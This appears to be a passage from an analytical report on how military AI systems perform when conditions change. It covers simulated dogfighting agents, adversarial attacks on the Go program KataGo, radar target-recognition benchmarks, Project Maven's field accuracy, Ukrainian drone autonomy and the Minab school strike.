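The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020 made such policies famous. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited eight teams to build programs that could fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one gun fights. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) explain that the organisers supplied opponents for the teams to train against. The simplest flew straight and level, and the best had learned by playing against earlier versions of itself. The winning program, by Heron Systems, then beat an F-16 pilot 5–0, though the pilot lasted longer in the last fight after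 trying more aggressive manoeuvres. DeMay and colleagues concede that the contest had unrealistic features, such as "perfect state information", which meant the program always knew exactly where its opponent was.

Lockheed Martin's program, described in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), came second. It trained against thirty different opponents as well as itself, but its results still varied from one opponent to another. In sets of 100 fights, one version won 58 and lost 15 against the team's earliest complete program, but won only 38 and lost 26 against an opponent with a more cautious shooting style. The program's outputs also differed by about a millionth between graphics processors, and at fifty decisions a second this was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The team solved this problem by cutting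 off the later decimal places during training.

### From the simulator to the aircraft

Developers loaded AI software onto the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The first AI-controlled dogfight followed in September 2023. In *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, Copp (2024) describes a later flight against a human pilot. The chief test pilot told her that until you fly, "it's all guesswork". She reports that engineers feed the flight data back into the simulator.

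Much of the combat was still simulated. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025) reports that some AI agents fought a simulated adversary at long range and others dogfought computer-generated opponents. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a test pilot, adds that the aircraft had no real-world sensors and faced no uncooperative adversaries, and that the teams prepared for a fixed task with fixed observations. The flights were therefore a better test of whether the flying would transfer than of whether the tactics would.

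Tests in 2026 removed some of these simplifications. In April, an AI agent on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. The next upgrade will add a radar, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Even if all 27 were independent and no attempt failed, the true failure rate could still be about 10%. Intercepting a jet is also easier than defeating one that fights back.

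DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, which engineers had fitted with a kit for autonomous flight. The programme's manager told Aerospace America that earlier agents had perfect information, but the new ones will have to use the same sensors as human pilots. The plan is to progress from dogfights to four-against-four combat beyond visual range, with simulated weapons. The manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

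In separate tests, the X-62A's AI had to evade missiles. Student test pilots wrote algorithms to measure how closely each flight matched the simulation, according to BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*. A close match would be good evidence that the simulator represents the aircraft correctly, but much weaker evidence about how an enemy missile crew would behave.

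### An unfamiliar opponent

The board game Go has no sensors, no weather and no gap between simulator and reality, so researchers can use it to study the effect of a new opponent alone. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

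The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. It beats KataGo by tricking it into losing a large ring of stones, a danger that a human would notice. The moves were all legal under the rules KataGo had trained on, but millions of games against itself had not prepared it for them. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help. Playing strength is therefore not a simple ranking, since amateurs beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A policy that defeats expert pilots might likewise lose to a strange manoeuvre that no expert would try.

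Attempts to repair KataGo have only partly worked. Its developer began adding examples of the ring attack to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved versions (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One used a different trick to beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games, with KataGo at a moderate search setting. Another used a larger ring to beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched very deeply.

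Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. The final defender usually beat the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defender, won 81% of games at a moderate search setting. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with another did not remove the weakness either. The defences did make attacks harder when the defender searched deeply.

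These attackers could query a copy of the program as often as they liked, which an enemy may not be able to do. An army that captured a working weapon might be able to, but one that only saw the weapon in combat would have far fewer chances to experiment. Still, if somebody found a weakness that people can exploit without a computer, knowledge of it could spread quickly.

Self-play, in which a program trains against itself, is partly a response to the narrowness of policies trained against scripted opponents. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that chase one another, warns that simple self-play can cycle through the same strategies or lose earlier skills. For example, in *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), two programs learned a territory game by playing each other. After 8,000 games, one of them won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, but after 12,000 it won only 21.6%.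 Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout, so that number alone would not have revealed the collapse.

Testers can search for such weaknesses by training new opponents against a finished policy, as *GARIP* (2026) does with board games. Its training method keeps a policy close to a running average of its past versions. A policy trained by plain self-play beat the GARIP policy in 59% of their games. But newly trained opponents won at least 76% of their games against the self-play policy, compared with 43% against the GARIP policy at Connect Four and 55% at Othello. A knockout tournament like the AlphaDogfight final could therefore pick the policy that a determined enemy would find easier to beat.

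A policy can also perform poorly with a new partner. Research on larger formations still rewards each aircraft individually, according to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*. A policy could therefore earn a high score in training even if the enemy shot down its wingman. Two copies of a policy that trained together may also come to rely on habits that a human wingman doesn't share. The AlphaDogfight victories provide no evidence about either problem, because every aircraft fought alone.

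## How far does performance fall in controlled tests?

To measure how much one change reduces performance, an experimenter has to keep everything else the same. That is much easier with pictures of parked vehicles than with aircraft in combat, so the clearest public evidence comes from image recognition. The most detailed experiments use synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and in any weather and combines the echoes that an aircraft collects along its flight path into a picture of the ground.

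### The MSTAR tests

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies on recognising targets in radar images still use MSTAR, a 1990s dataset of vehicles on grassland. MSTAR's main test covers ten types of military vehicle, including the T-72 tank, with one vehicle in the centre of each image. Under the "standard operating condition", researchers train a model on images taken with the radar looking down at 17° and test it on images taken at 15°. Modern networks are right about 99% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

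The "extended operating conditions" make the test images less like the training images. The radar may view the vehicle from a steeper angle, the vehicle may be a different version of the same type, or researchers may add noise to the image or hide part of the vehicle. The usual test of a steeper angle uses only three vehicle types, because MSTAR has few steep images of the others. On this test, the methods surveyed in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) averaged 98% accuracy at 30° and 76% at 45°, compared with 33% for guessing.

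A change of 13° seemed to barely reduce accuracy, while a change of 28° reduced it by about a quarter. Accuracy is much lower on newer datasets with more vehicle types, and part of the 99% accuracy has little to do with the vehicles themselves.

### Recognition without the vehicle

Removing the vehicle from the images tests how much networks rely on the grass more directly than the breakdown by Li and colleagues does. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and trained and tested a network on what remained. The network identified the vehicle correctly 73% of the time. The same kind of network scored 99.1% with whole images and 98.5% with only the vehicle and a little ground around it. A network can therefore do very well on MSTAR by relying on the vehicle,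 but the test doesn't require it to.

Radar researchers have published warnings about this since 2004. In one experiment that Shaya cites, a network's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when the researchers removed the ground from the test images, and to 27% when they removed the vehicle instead. The network had trained on whole images, so the blank areas were new to it and may have caused some of the loss. Shaya avoided this problem by blanking the same area in training and testing.

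A model's reliance on the ground does little harm when it is tested on grass similar to that in its training images. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) describes a training method that reduces this reliance. On four MSTAR vehicle types at 30°, the method raised accuracy only from 96.4% to 98.4%. To measure the harm elsewhere, researchers needed images of the same vehicles in different places.

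### Training on simulated images

A military may have no radar images of a new enemy vehicle and have to simulate them from a 3D model. The US Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE dataset in 2019 to study the effect of using simulated images. It pairs about 1,300 real radar images, covering ten vehicle types, with simulations of the same vehicles from the same angles. In the hardest version of the test, a model is trained only on simulated images and tested only on real ones.

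Inkawhich (2025), in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, a report from the same laboratory, tried this with large pretrained models. Developers train such a model on a huge collection of images, usually without labels, and then adapt it to a particular task with a smaller labelled set. Without adaptation, DINOv2, a model pretrained on photographs from the web, grouped the radar images by whether they were real or simulated instead of by vehicle, and a simple classifier using its output scored 21%. Adapting it with the labelled simulations raised the score to 59%. SARATR-X, which was pretrained on radar images, reached 89%.

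After adaptation, DINOv2 and SARATR-X both scored over 99% on the standard MSTAR test, which uses real training images. The test with simulated training images differs in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that the simulated images lowered DINOv2's score by about 40 percentage points and SARATR-X's by about 10.

The loss could be larger in practice. SAMPLE's creators had detailed information about the actual vehicles, which is unlikely in a real operation, according to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026). They also shifted the real images so that the vehicles lined up with the simulated ones, and *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that this requires already having a matching pair of real and simulated images. However, better simulations might recover some of the loss, because SAMPLE's simulated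 ground is a uniform rough surface that looks noticeably different from real ground (*Soft Segmented Randomization*, 2024).

### A change of scene

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. They used a radar on a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, an area of sandstone and an area of bare soil. The dataset has about 97,000 different images, each counted twice in the published total of 194,324 because it is provided in two coordinate systems. When the training and test images were a random mix of all conditions, the best of ten models scored 96.4%. When the training images came from the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and the test images came from the other three, the models scored between 13% and 34%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

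The models had an easier task than a weapon would, because each image already contained a single vehicle. In a separate test, models had to both find and label the vehicle, and the best combined score fell from 95.5 out of 100 to 37.2 in the new scenes.

Shaya repeated the change of scene with parts of the images blanked out, which gave these accuracies:

| What the network saw | Scenes from training | New scenes |
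|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Removing the ground from the images lowered the network's accuracy in the scenes it had trained on but raised it by 8 points in new ones. With the ground included, accuracy fell by 74 points when the scene changed. It still fell by 64 points for a network shown little except the vehicle, so reliance on the background explains only a small part of the fall. Another likely cause is that the vehicles themselves look different in new scenes. Liu and colleagues note that buildings and trees can block the radar's view of a vehicle, and that echoes from nearby trees can overlap with the vehicle's own.

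The change of scene seems to cause most of the drop in score, although the test images differ in other ways too. The city images, for example, show vehicles from more closely spaced directions than the training images and use only one of the two radar frequencies. But the factory images match the sandstone images in both respects, and Shaya's network still scored only 24% on them.

The starting figure of 96.8% is probably too high. Shaya warns that images of one vehicle taken from similar angles are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies of training images into the test set. A fairer, lower starting figure would make the fall somewhat smaller.

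Changes to the radar itself lowered performance less. Liu and colleagues trained models on images at one radar frequency and tested them at another, and the best model scored 89%. When they changed the polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves), the best score was 85%. The models were much worse at recognising a vehicle from a new side. After training on views from one sixth of the circle around each vehicle, the best model scored only 29% on views from the rest.

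### A change of angle

Shaya also tested the effect of changing the radar's downward viewing angle, using the same 40 vehicle types and training every network on 230 images of each. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on new images at that angle. Their average score fell to 58% when the test angle differed by 15°, 39% when it differed by 30°, and 26% when it differed by 45°.

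This is far worse than the MSTAR result, where a change of 13° barely mattered. In the MSTAR test, a model has to tell apart three or four very different military vehicles on similar ground, while ATRNet-STAR has 40 types, many of them alike, in several scenes. Shaya's networks also had few training images. A small loss on MSTAR is therefore weak evidence that a model will work well at new angles in general.

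Spreading the 230 images over more angles did not improve accuracy. When the nearest training angle was 15° away, accuracy averaged 58% with one training angle and 56% with three. Shaya did not test whether more angles would help if each had plenty of images.

Training on only some vehicle types at a new angle can be worse than training on none at that angle. In another experiment, Shaya trained networks on all 40 types at 15° but on only 30 of them at 60°. At 60°, these networks recognised the other 10 types only 9% of the time, compared with 22% for networks trained without any 60° images. They labelled about 90% of the images of those 10 types as one of the 30 types they had trained on at that angle. Shaya suggests that they had learned to treat the look of a 60° image as a sign that the vehicle was one of those 30.

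The networks still scored 69% on the 30 types, so a user might well have thought they could handle the steep angle. An army could create the same problem by adding many steep-angle images of its own vehicles to a training set that has no such images of enemy vehicles. The model might then become more likely to label enemy vehicles as friendly.

### Can a military predict the loss?

A military might be able to predict how much a weapon's accuracy will fall in a new place by measuring beforehand how different that place is. Cody, Adams and Beling (2021) tried this with aerial photographs in *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation*. They trained a network to detect aircraft in about 20,000 images from Southern California and tested it on about 12,000 from Northern California. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 85%, which made its error rate about seven times as high.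 They consider this difference large enough to count as failure in a defence system.

To measure the distance between the regions, they reduced each image to two numbers and fitted a probability distribution to each batch of 100 images. They then compared pairs of distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P, Q) = Σ p_i · log(p_i / q_i),

where p_i and q_i are the probabilities that P and Q give to outcome i. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Two batches from Southern California were 5.60 apart on average, and batches from the two different regions were 5.97 apart.

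Cody and colleagues argue that operators could use such distances to decide whether to deploy a model. Distance and errors both increased, which supports them, but the distance grew by only 7% while errors grew sevenfold. One pair of regions is not enough to predict accuracy at other distances, such as 6.5. Cody and colleagues also found that the aircraft images the network got wrong were about twice as far from the Southern California aircraft images as those it got right. But this calculation requires knowing which images the network got wrong, which a military would not know in advance.

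In a second experiment in the same paper, a model that detected faults in a hydraulic actuator was 98% accurate until engineers took the actuator apart and rebuilt it. The model then did little better than guessing. On a scale from 0 to 1, sensor readings from the healthy actuator had shifted by 0.22 and those from the damaged actuator by 0.54. Engineers usually have readings only from healthy machines, so they would underestimate the change. A military could make the same mistake in a new region, because it can photograph the roads long before it has pictures of enemy vehicles on them.

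The radar's angle is a simpler measure of distance, because the operator knows it before taking an image. Shaya recommends passing an image to an analyst if its angle is far from those in the training images of any vehicle type it might show. The angle predicts accuracy only roughly. At a difference of 15°, accuracy ranged from 42% to 72% depending on the two angles.

Piratla proposes a more general method. Developers list the conditions that might change, and a statistical model estimates the learned model's accuracy for every combination of them from a limited number of labelled examples. A military could use this to find the learned model's weak points before deployment, but only for the conditions the developers listed.

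### Do larger models close the gap?

Inkawhich compared three versions of DINOv2 on ATRNet-STAR. The first had learned only from web photographs. The second had also trained on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images from other datasets, and the third on another 68,000 unlabelled images from ATRNet-STAR itself. Inkawhich then adapted each version with labelled training images for each test, by training a small number of extra parameters. A more recent model, from Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XuanJian-DINOSAR*, also started from DINOv2 and trained on about 367,000 unlabelled radar images, including the same 68,000. The accuracies under each change were:

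| What changed | Web photographs only | With other radar images | With ATRNet-STAR images | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 23% | 27% | 48% | 48% |
| Downward angle | 46% | 44% | 64% | 71% |
| Side facing the radar | 35% | 37% | 66% | 77% |
| Polarisation | 88% | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Radar frequency | 95% | 94% | 98% | 98% |

All three of Inkawhich's versions scored at least 98% on the standard test, so that test would not have revealed how differently they cope with change. Radar images from other datasets made almost no difference to the five results. Unlabelled ATRNet-STAR images helped a great deal. For the change of scene, they closed about a third of the gap between the first version's score in new scenes and its standard score:

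(47.6 − 23.0) / (98.6 − 23.0) ≈ 33%.

However, the unlabelled images used for pretraining included many of the test images. The models trained on 68,091 of the dataset's 97,375 images, which leaves 29,284 outside the pretraining data. The scene test uses 77,791 images, so at least 48,507 of them, or 62%, were in the pretraining data. Wu and colleagues write that they kept test images out of pretraining, but they list the same 68,091 images among their data, so the same arithmetic applies to their model.

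Inkawhich discusses this overlap and reasonably argues that the test is still realistic for some uses, because a developer may be able to collect unlabelled images from a new setting and train on them first. The results in the last two columns therefore estimate what a military could gain if it already had radar images of the relevant vehicles in the new place. If it did not, the 27% in the second column is a better guide. HDANet, an older network designed for radar images, did better in the tests by Liu and colleagues, with 34%. Its training included the extra task of separating the vehicle from its background.

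Using a bigger model helped even less. Inkawhich tested a version of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, with 6.7 billion parameters, almost eighty times as many as the DINOv2 model in the table. Without adaptation, DINOv3 scored 6.3% in new scenes and DINOv2 scored 6.2%. Inkawhich did not adapt this DINOv3 model to the task, and doing so might have shown a bigger difference.

Pretraining on radar images may strengthen a model's reliance on background. When Shaya removed the vehicles from MSTAR images, SARATR-X, which was pretrained on radar images, scored 79%, compared with 73% for a network pretrained on photographs. Both scored 99.1% on whole images. SARATR-X learned by filling in hidden parts of radar images. Shaya suggests that this teaches a model a lot about the texture of the ground, but has not tested the idea.

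Photographs can help train a radar model to recognize targets. *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models* (2026) describes a method in which the radar model learns to match, for each vehicle type, the output that an optical model produces from photographs of that type. This improved radar recognition even though the finished model received no photographs. The experiments covered only civilian vehicles.

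Evidence from other fields is more encouraging. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) evaluated more than 500 models on three real-world tasks. It scored each model on accuracy under familiar conditions, accuracy after a shift, resistance to deliberate attack, calibration, and the ability to flag unfamiliar inputs. Adapting large pretrained models, using more training data, and combining several models each raised the average of the five scores. But the scores were largely independent, so a higher average doesn't guarantee that a model is more accurate in a new place.

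### From test vehicles to real targets

War is likely to be harder than these tests in several respects. The datasets contain few kinds of vehicle, and the scenes are staged. MSTAR's main test has ten military types, and the 40 types in ATRNet-STAR are all civilian. The team that collected ATRNet-STAR parked the vehicles a set distance apart and flew mostly at night, in light wind and without rain. None of the experiments above isolates a change of season, and none includes an enemy who hides vehicles or puts out decoys. In nearly all of them, models were tested only on types of vehicle they had trained on.

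In other respects, a weapon's task may be easier than the test. Mistaking one saloon car for another counts as an error on ATRNet-STAR, but would not matter to a weapon that only has to tell cars from tanks. The published scores don't separate harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, criticises researchers for relying on single accuracy figures, which don't show how well a model copes with new conditions.

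The fall from 97% to 23% on ATRNet-STAR shows that a model can score almost perfectly on familiar scenes and still fail on most images of the same vehicle types somewhere else. It is not an estimate of how any fielded weapon would perform, because militaries have classified images and models that outside researchers cannot test. Their image libraries may cover many more vehicles, angles and places than the public ones, which would make the fall smaller wherever the coverage is good.

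## What has happened in trials and in war?

Most public evidence about how military models perform in the field consists of figures that officers, officials and manufacturers have given to journalists. They rarely say how many images or missions a percentage is based on, or exactly what it measures. Several things also usually changed at once. A field case can therefore show that a model failed in new conditions, but it seldom shows why, or how far performance fell.

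### The Air Force test

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program had performed well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. The Air Force then gave the program data from a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90%, according to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

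The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, so nobody can tell from this account which change caused the errors. The angle alone might have caused them, since a 45° change reduced accuracy from more than 80% to 26% in Shaya's experiments with radar images of vehicles. The number of missiles alone might also explain them, because a program that can mark only one missile per image will find at most 25% of the missiles when each image contains four.

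The account doesn't give a score for the original conditions or the number of images, so we don't know how far the program's score fell. The evidence that the program was overconfident is stronger. Suppose the Air Force used only eight independent images and the program got two right. A program that was really right 90% of the time would do that badly in about one in 43,000 such tests.

A program this overconfident would be dangerous in a weapon. Among 100 detections with a score of 0.90, an operator would expect 10 mistakes but get 75.

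Simpson blamed the Air Force for supplying the wrong training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that models become brittle when too many of their training images come from one vantage point. Militaries often have many overhead pictures and few from other angles, but this program failed on the overhead view. So the Air Force may have had suitable pictures and not used them, although overhead pictures of enemy missiles may have been scarce.

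*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Military Times article also carried by Air Force Times, tells the story more dramatically, giving the 25% as the program's accuracy "in real conditions". But Simpson was describing a test of an experimental program, and nothing in the original account suggests that anyone had used it in an operation.

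### Maven in new theatres

Project Maven has a much longer record in the field. Most of what the public knows about its accuracy comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) and her earlier reporting for Bloomberg.

The Pentagon first used Maven's algorithms in Somalia in 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a book review (Kraus, 2026), recounts that special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. During one raid, an algorithm detected someone in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

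*Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, reports that the algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia and, the following year, trees as people and rocks as buildings in Afghanistan. Maven's developers were collecting their video in these places, among others. A low score in the field is therefore not in itself evidence of distribution shift, since a model may perform poorly everywhere.

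Separating the two explanations requires scores for the same models in two places, and the closest example comes from the Philippines. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy fell to "30 percent or lower", and that the objects were different as well as the background. The new background is covariate shift, and the new objects may have included unknown classes, but the figures don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

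In 2022, American staff began using Maven in another unfamiliar environment, Ukraine. Manson says the algorithms could not recognise tanks or other objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30% and stayed low until the vendors retrained the algorithms on new images. The algorithms also could not tell tanks that had lost their turrets from intact ones, so staff could not use them to assess battle damage. This failure was partly due to a change of task, because staff now needed to know which tanks could still fight.

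Maven nevertheless became useful in Ukraine. Kraus reports that American staff used it to pass 267 possible targets to the Ukrainians on their busiest day. Speed was one of its attractions. Earlier, an analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a planned drone strike. When the Maven team ran the same video through an algorithm, it detected him in less than a second. This is a single case, and the team already knew the shepherd was there, but it shows how a model with a mediocre score could still prevent a death.

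Water has caused other problems. Manson says a drop of ocean spray can interfere with tracking on a boat with only one camera. Even training the model on a very large collection of ship pictures may not help if the lens is wet.

### What Maven's percentages measure

The published figures use several different terms for Maven's performance.

| Condition | Figure | Term used | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
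| Afghanistan | 70% | Success rate | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% | Success rate | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | Accuracy | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | Detection score | The Wire China |
| Overall | About 60% | Correct identification | Air Force Times |
| Bad weather or poor visibility | Under 30% | Correct identification | Air Force Times |

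Any of these terms could mean precision or recall. Suppose there are 100 tanks in an area. One model finds 60 of them and raises no false alarms. Another finds only 6 and raises 4 false alarms. An official could describe either model as 60% successful, using recall for the first and precision for the second, although the first finds ten times as many tanks.

Long after its introduction in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, searching 27 square kilometres would produce 270 false detections, about as many as the 267 possible targets that staff passed on during their busiest day. People had to remove these errors. One officer told Manson about agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The detections on his screen may have been mostly right, or he may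 have stopped checking them carefully.

Air Force Times compares Maven's 60% with 84% for human analysts, and attributes the figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. The 24-point gap suggests that analysts were better at recognising objects. The gap in bad weather is unknown, because there is no bad-weather figure for analysts. Fog also makes recognition harder for people, so subtracting Maven's 30% in bad weather from the analysts' 84% would exaggerate Maven's disadvantage.

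The origin of the 84% is also unclear. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team found accuracy hard to test, partly because it had no human baseline. The Pentagon may have measured a baseline later, or only for certain objects. If it covered only certain objects, the 84% would not apply to everything that analysts do.

The Maven team also objected that such comparisons ignore how much ground an algorithm can cover. If analysts recognise 84% of vehicles but have time to search only a tenth of an area, they will find about 8% of the vehicles in it. A model that recognises 60% and searches the whole area will find 60%, though someone still has to deal with its false alarms. The objection is sound for a system that helps analysts decide where to look, but much weaker for a weapon that has to determine whether a particular object is a tank.

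All the figures in the table appear to trace back to Manson's reporting, so the reviews and interviews that repeat them do not independently confirm them. Manson conducted hundreds of interviews for her book. Outsiders have few ways to check the figures because Maven's budget is classified and the programme has been exempt from journalists' freedom of information requests for years. Kraus praises Manson's neutrality but says her sources may sometimes have given her a curated view.

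The collapse in the Philippines is credible because people who work on a programme have little reason to invent embarrassing failures. However, members of a team that later improved its software may exaggerate how badly it worked at first. The drop from 70% to 30% is good evidence that the move seriously reduced performance, but not that the reduction was exactly 40 percentage points. The comparison with analysts is more than two years old, so it is a poor guide to current models.

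### Hitting targets and finding them in Ukraine

Results from Ukraine's own drones are more encouraging. The pilot of a small attack drone normally steers it by watching its video, and jamming can cut the connection before the drone reaches its target. Software that takes over the steering raises the share of successful attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

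CSIS adds that attackers often need only one or two of these drones per target, instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the success rates. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the average number of drones needed for one success is 1/p, which gives

- 5 to 10 drones at a success rate of 10–20%
- about 1.3 to 1.4 drones at a success rate of 70–80%.

CSIS says attacks become "three to four times" more likely to succeed, but a rise in the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80% is an increase of between 3.5 and 8 times. The figures are probably rounded estimates rather than the results of a controlled comparison. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and manufacturers have an interest in a high success rate.

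The definition of success is also unclear. CSIS notes that precision is not very high, and that Ukrainian forces expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" instead of at a specific point on the target. If the older figure counted only direct hits, some of the improvement would come from the looser definition. The crews and missions may have differed too. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. Commanders might have given so few drones to their best crews, which would make the improvement look larger, or saved them for targets behind heavy jamming, which would make it look smaller.

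Even so, loose definitions and selection are unlikely to explain all of an increase this large, because a drone that can steer itself no longer depends on a radio link during its last seconds of flight. This doesn't conflict with Maven's failures in the Philippines and Ukraine, where it had to recognise vehicles from what it had learned elsewhere. If an operator has already chosen a vehicle, the drone's software only has to keep following it, and its picture of the vehicle comes from the same place, camera and weather as the attack.

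Ukrainian drones also use software to recognise targets, but the evidence on how well it works is more mixed. CSIS reports that the software's recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. A manufacturer that demonstrated its product on a clear day could therefore advertise about twice the range soldiers would usually get.

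The effect of camouflage is harder to assess. CSIS says the software counters camouflage and decoys that can deceive the human eye, but it also lists camouflaged targets among those that drones have difficulty tracking. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because "they are all still camouflaged". He thinks it works well in massive offensives, where targets are not hidden. His company builds semi-autonomous drones, so he has little commercial reason to understate what they can do. But he did not say how many missions his figure covers, and he was explaining why his company leaves the final decision to an operator.

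Air Force Times treats Maven's 60% as support for Matviyuk's estimate, but the two figures concern different software, and the 60% is not a measure of performance against camouflage. The CSIS figure does not contradict him either, because a success rate for attacks leaves out every vehicle that nobody attacked. For example, if software finds 45% of the vehicles in an area and 75% of attacks on those vehicles succeed, the attackers hit only

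0.45 × 0.75 ≈ 34%

of all the vehicles there.

The share of targets that software finds is especially difficult to measure in war, because a missed vehicle usually leaves no record. Soldiers can estimate it by comparing two searches of the same area. Suppose operators find 80 vehicles, software finds 50, and 40 vehicles are on both lists. The software found half of the operators' vehicles. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 50 vehicles are half of the total, which must then be

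80 × 50 / 40 = 100.

However, the operators and the software may both miss the best-hidden vehicles. If there are another 60 that neither found, the true total is 160 and the software has found only 31% of them. An estimate made this way would tend to be too high where camouflage is good. If Matviyuk's "less than half" counts only the vehicles his operators eventually found, the real share could be well below half.

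### The school in Minab

The public evidence points to a different kind of failure in the American strike on a school in Iran that critics of military AI often mention. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during classes. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Some earlier counts were higher, and *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave at least 175.

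Within two weeks, journalists reported the preliminary findings of a US military investigation. According to those findings, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database. The database still listed the school as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door, although a wall had separated them for about a decade. Satellite pictures that Amnesty International (2026) analysed show the wall, and people in front of the school, on 1 December 2025.

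One American analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military database, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Nobody transferred the correction, and planners kept using the old entry.

Like a fixed model, the entry described the world as it was when somebody last collected the data. But people maintained the entry and could have corrected it without retraining anything. A model that recognised every building perfectly would not have prevented the strike if it was used only to guide a missile to those coordinates. According to Air Force Times, former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame.

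AI may still have contributed indirectly. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from more than 150 sources. Калинин reports that some Central Command staff expected the system to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. If nobody had tested Maven for that task, they were relying on it outside the scope of its validation. Maven also could not have detected a conflict between the two records if it had access to only one of them. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the strike.

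Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, gives AI a larger share of the blame, arguing that AI-assisted targeting encouraged staff to work so fast that nobody took the time to check recent satellite pictures. He calculates that at about 500 targets a day, staff had just under three minutes for each. This assumes that they considered the targets one at a time and did no work in advance. The Minab coordinates had been in a database for years, so a lack of time on the day cannot fully explain why nobody checked them. Staff cuts may be a better explanation. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Калинин, and nobody from it reviewed the site before the strike.

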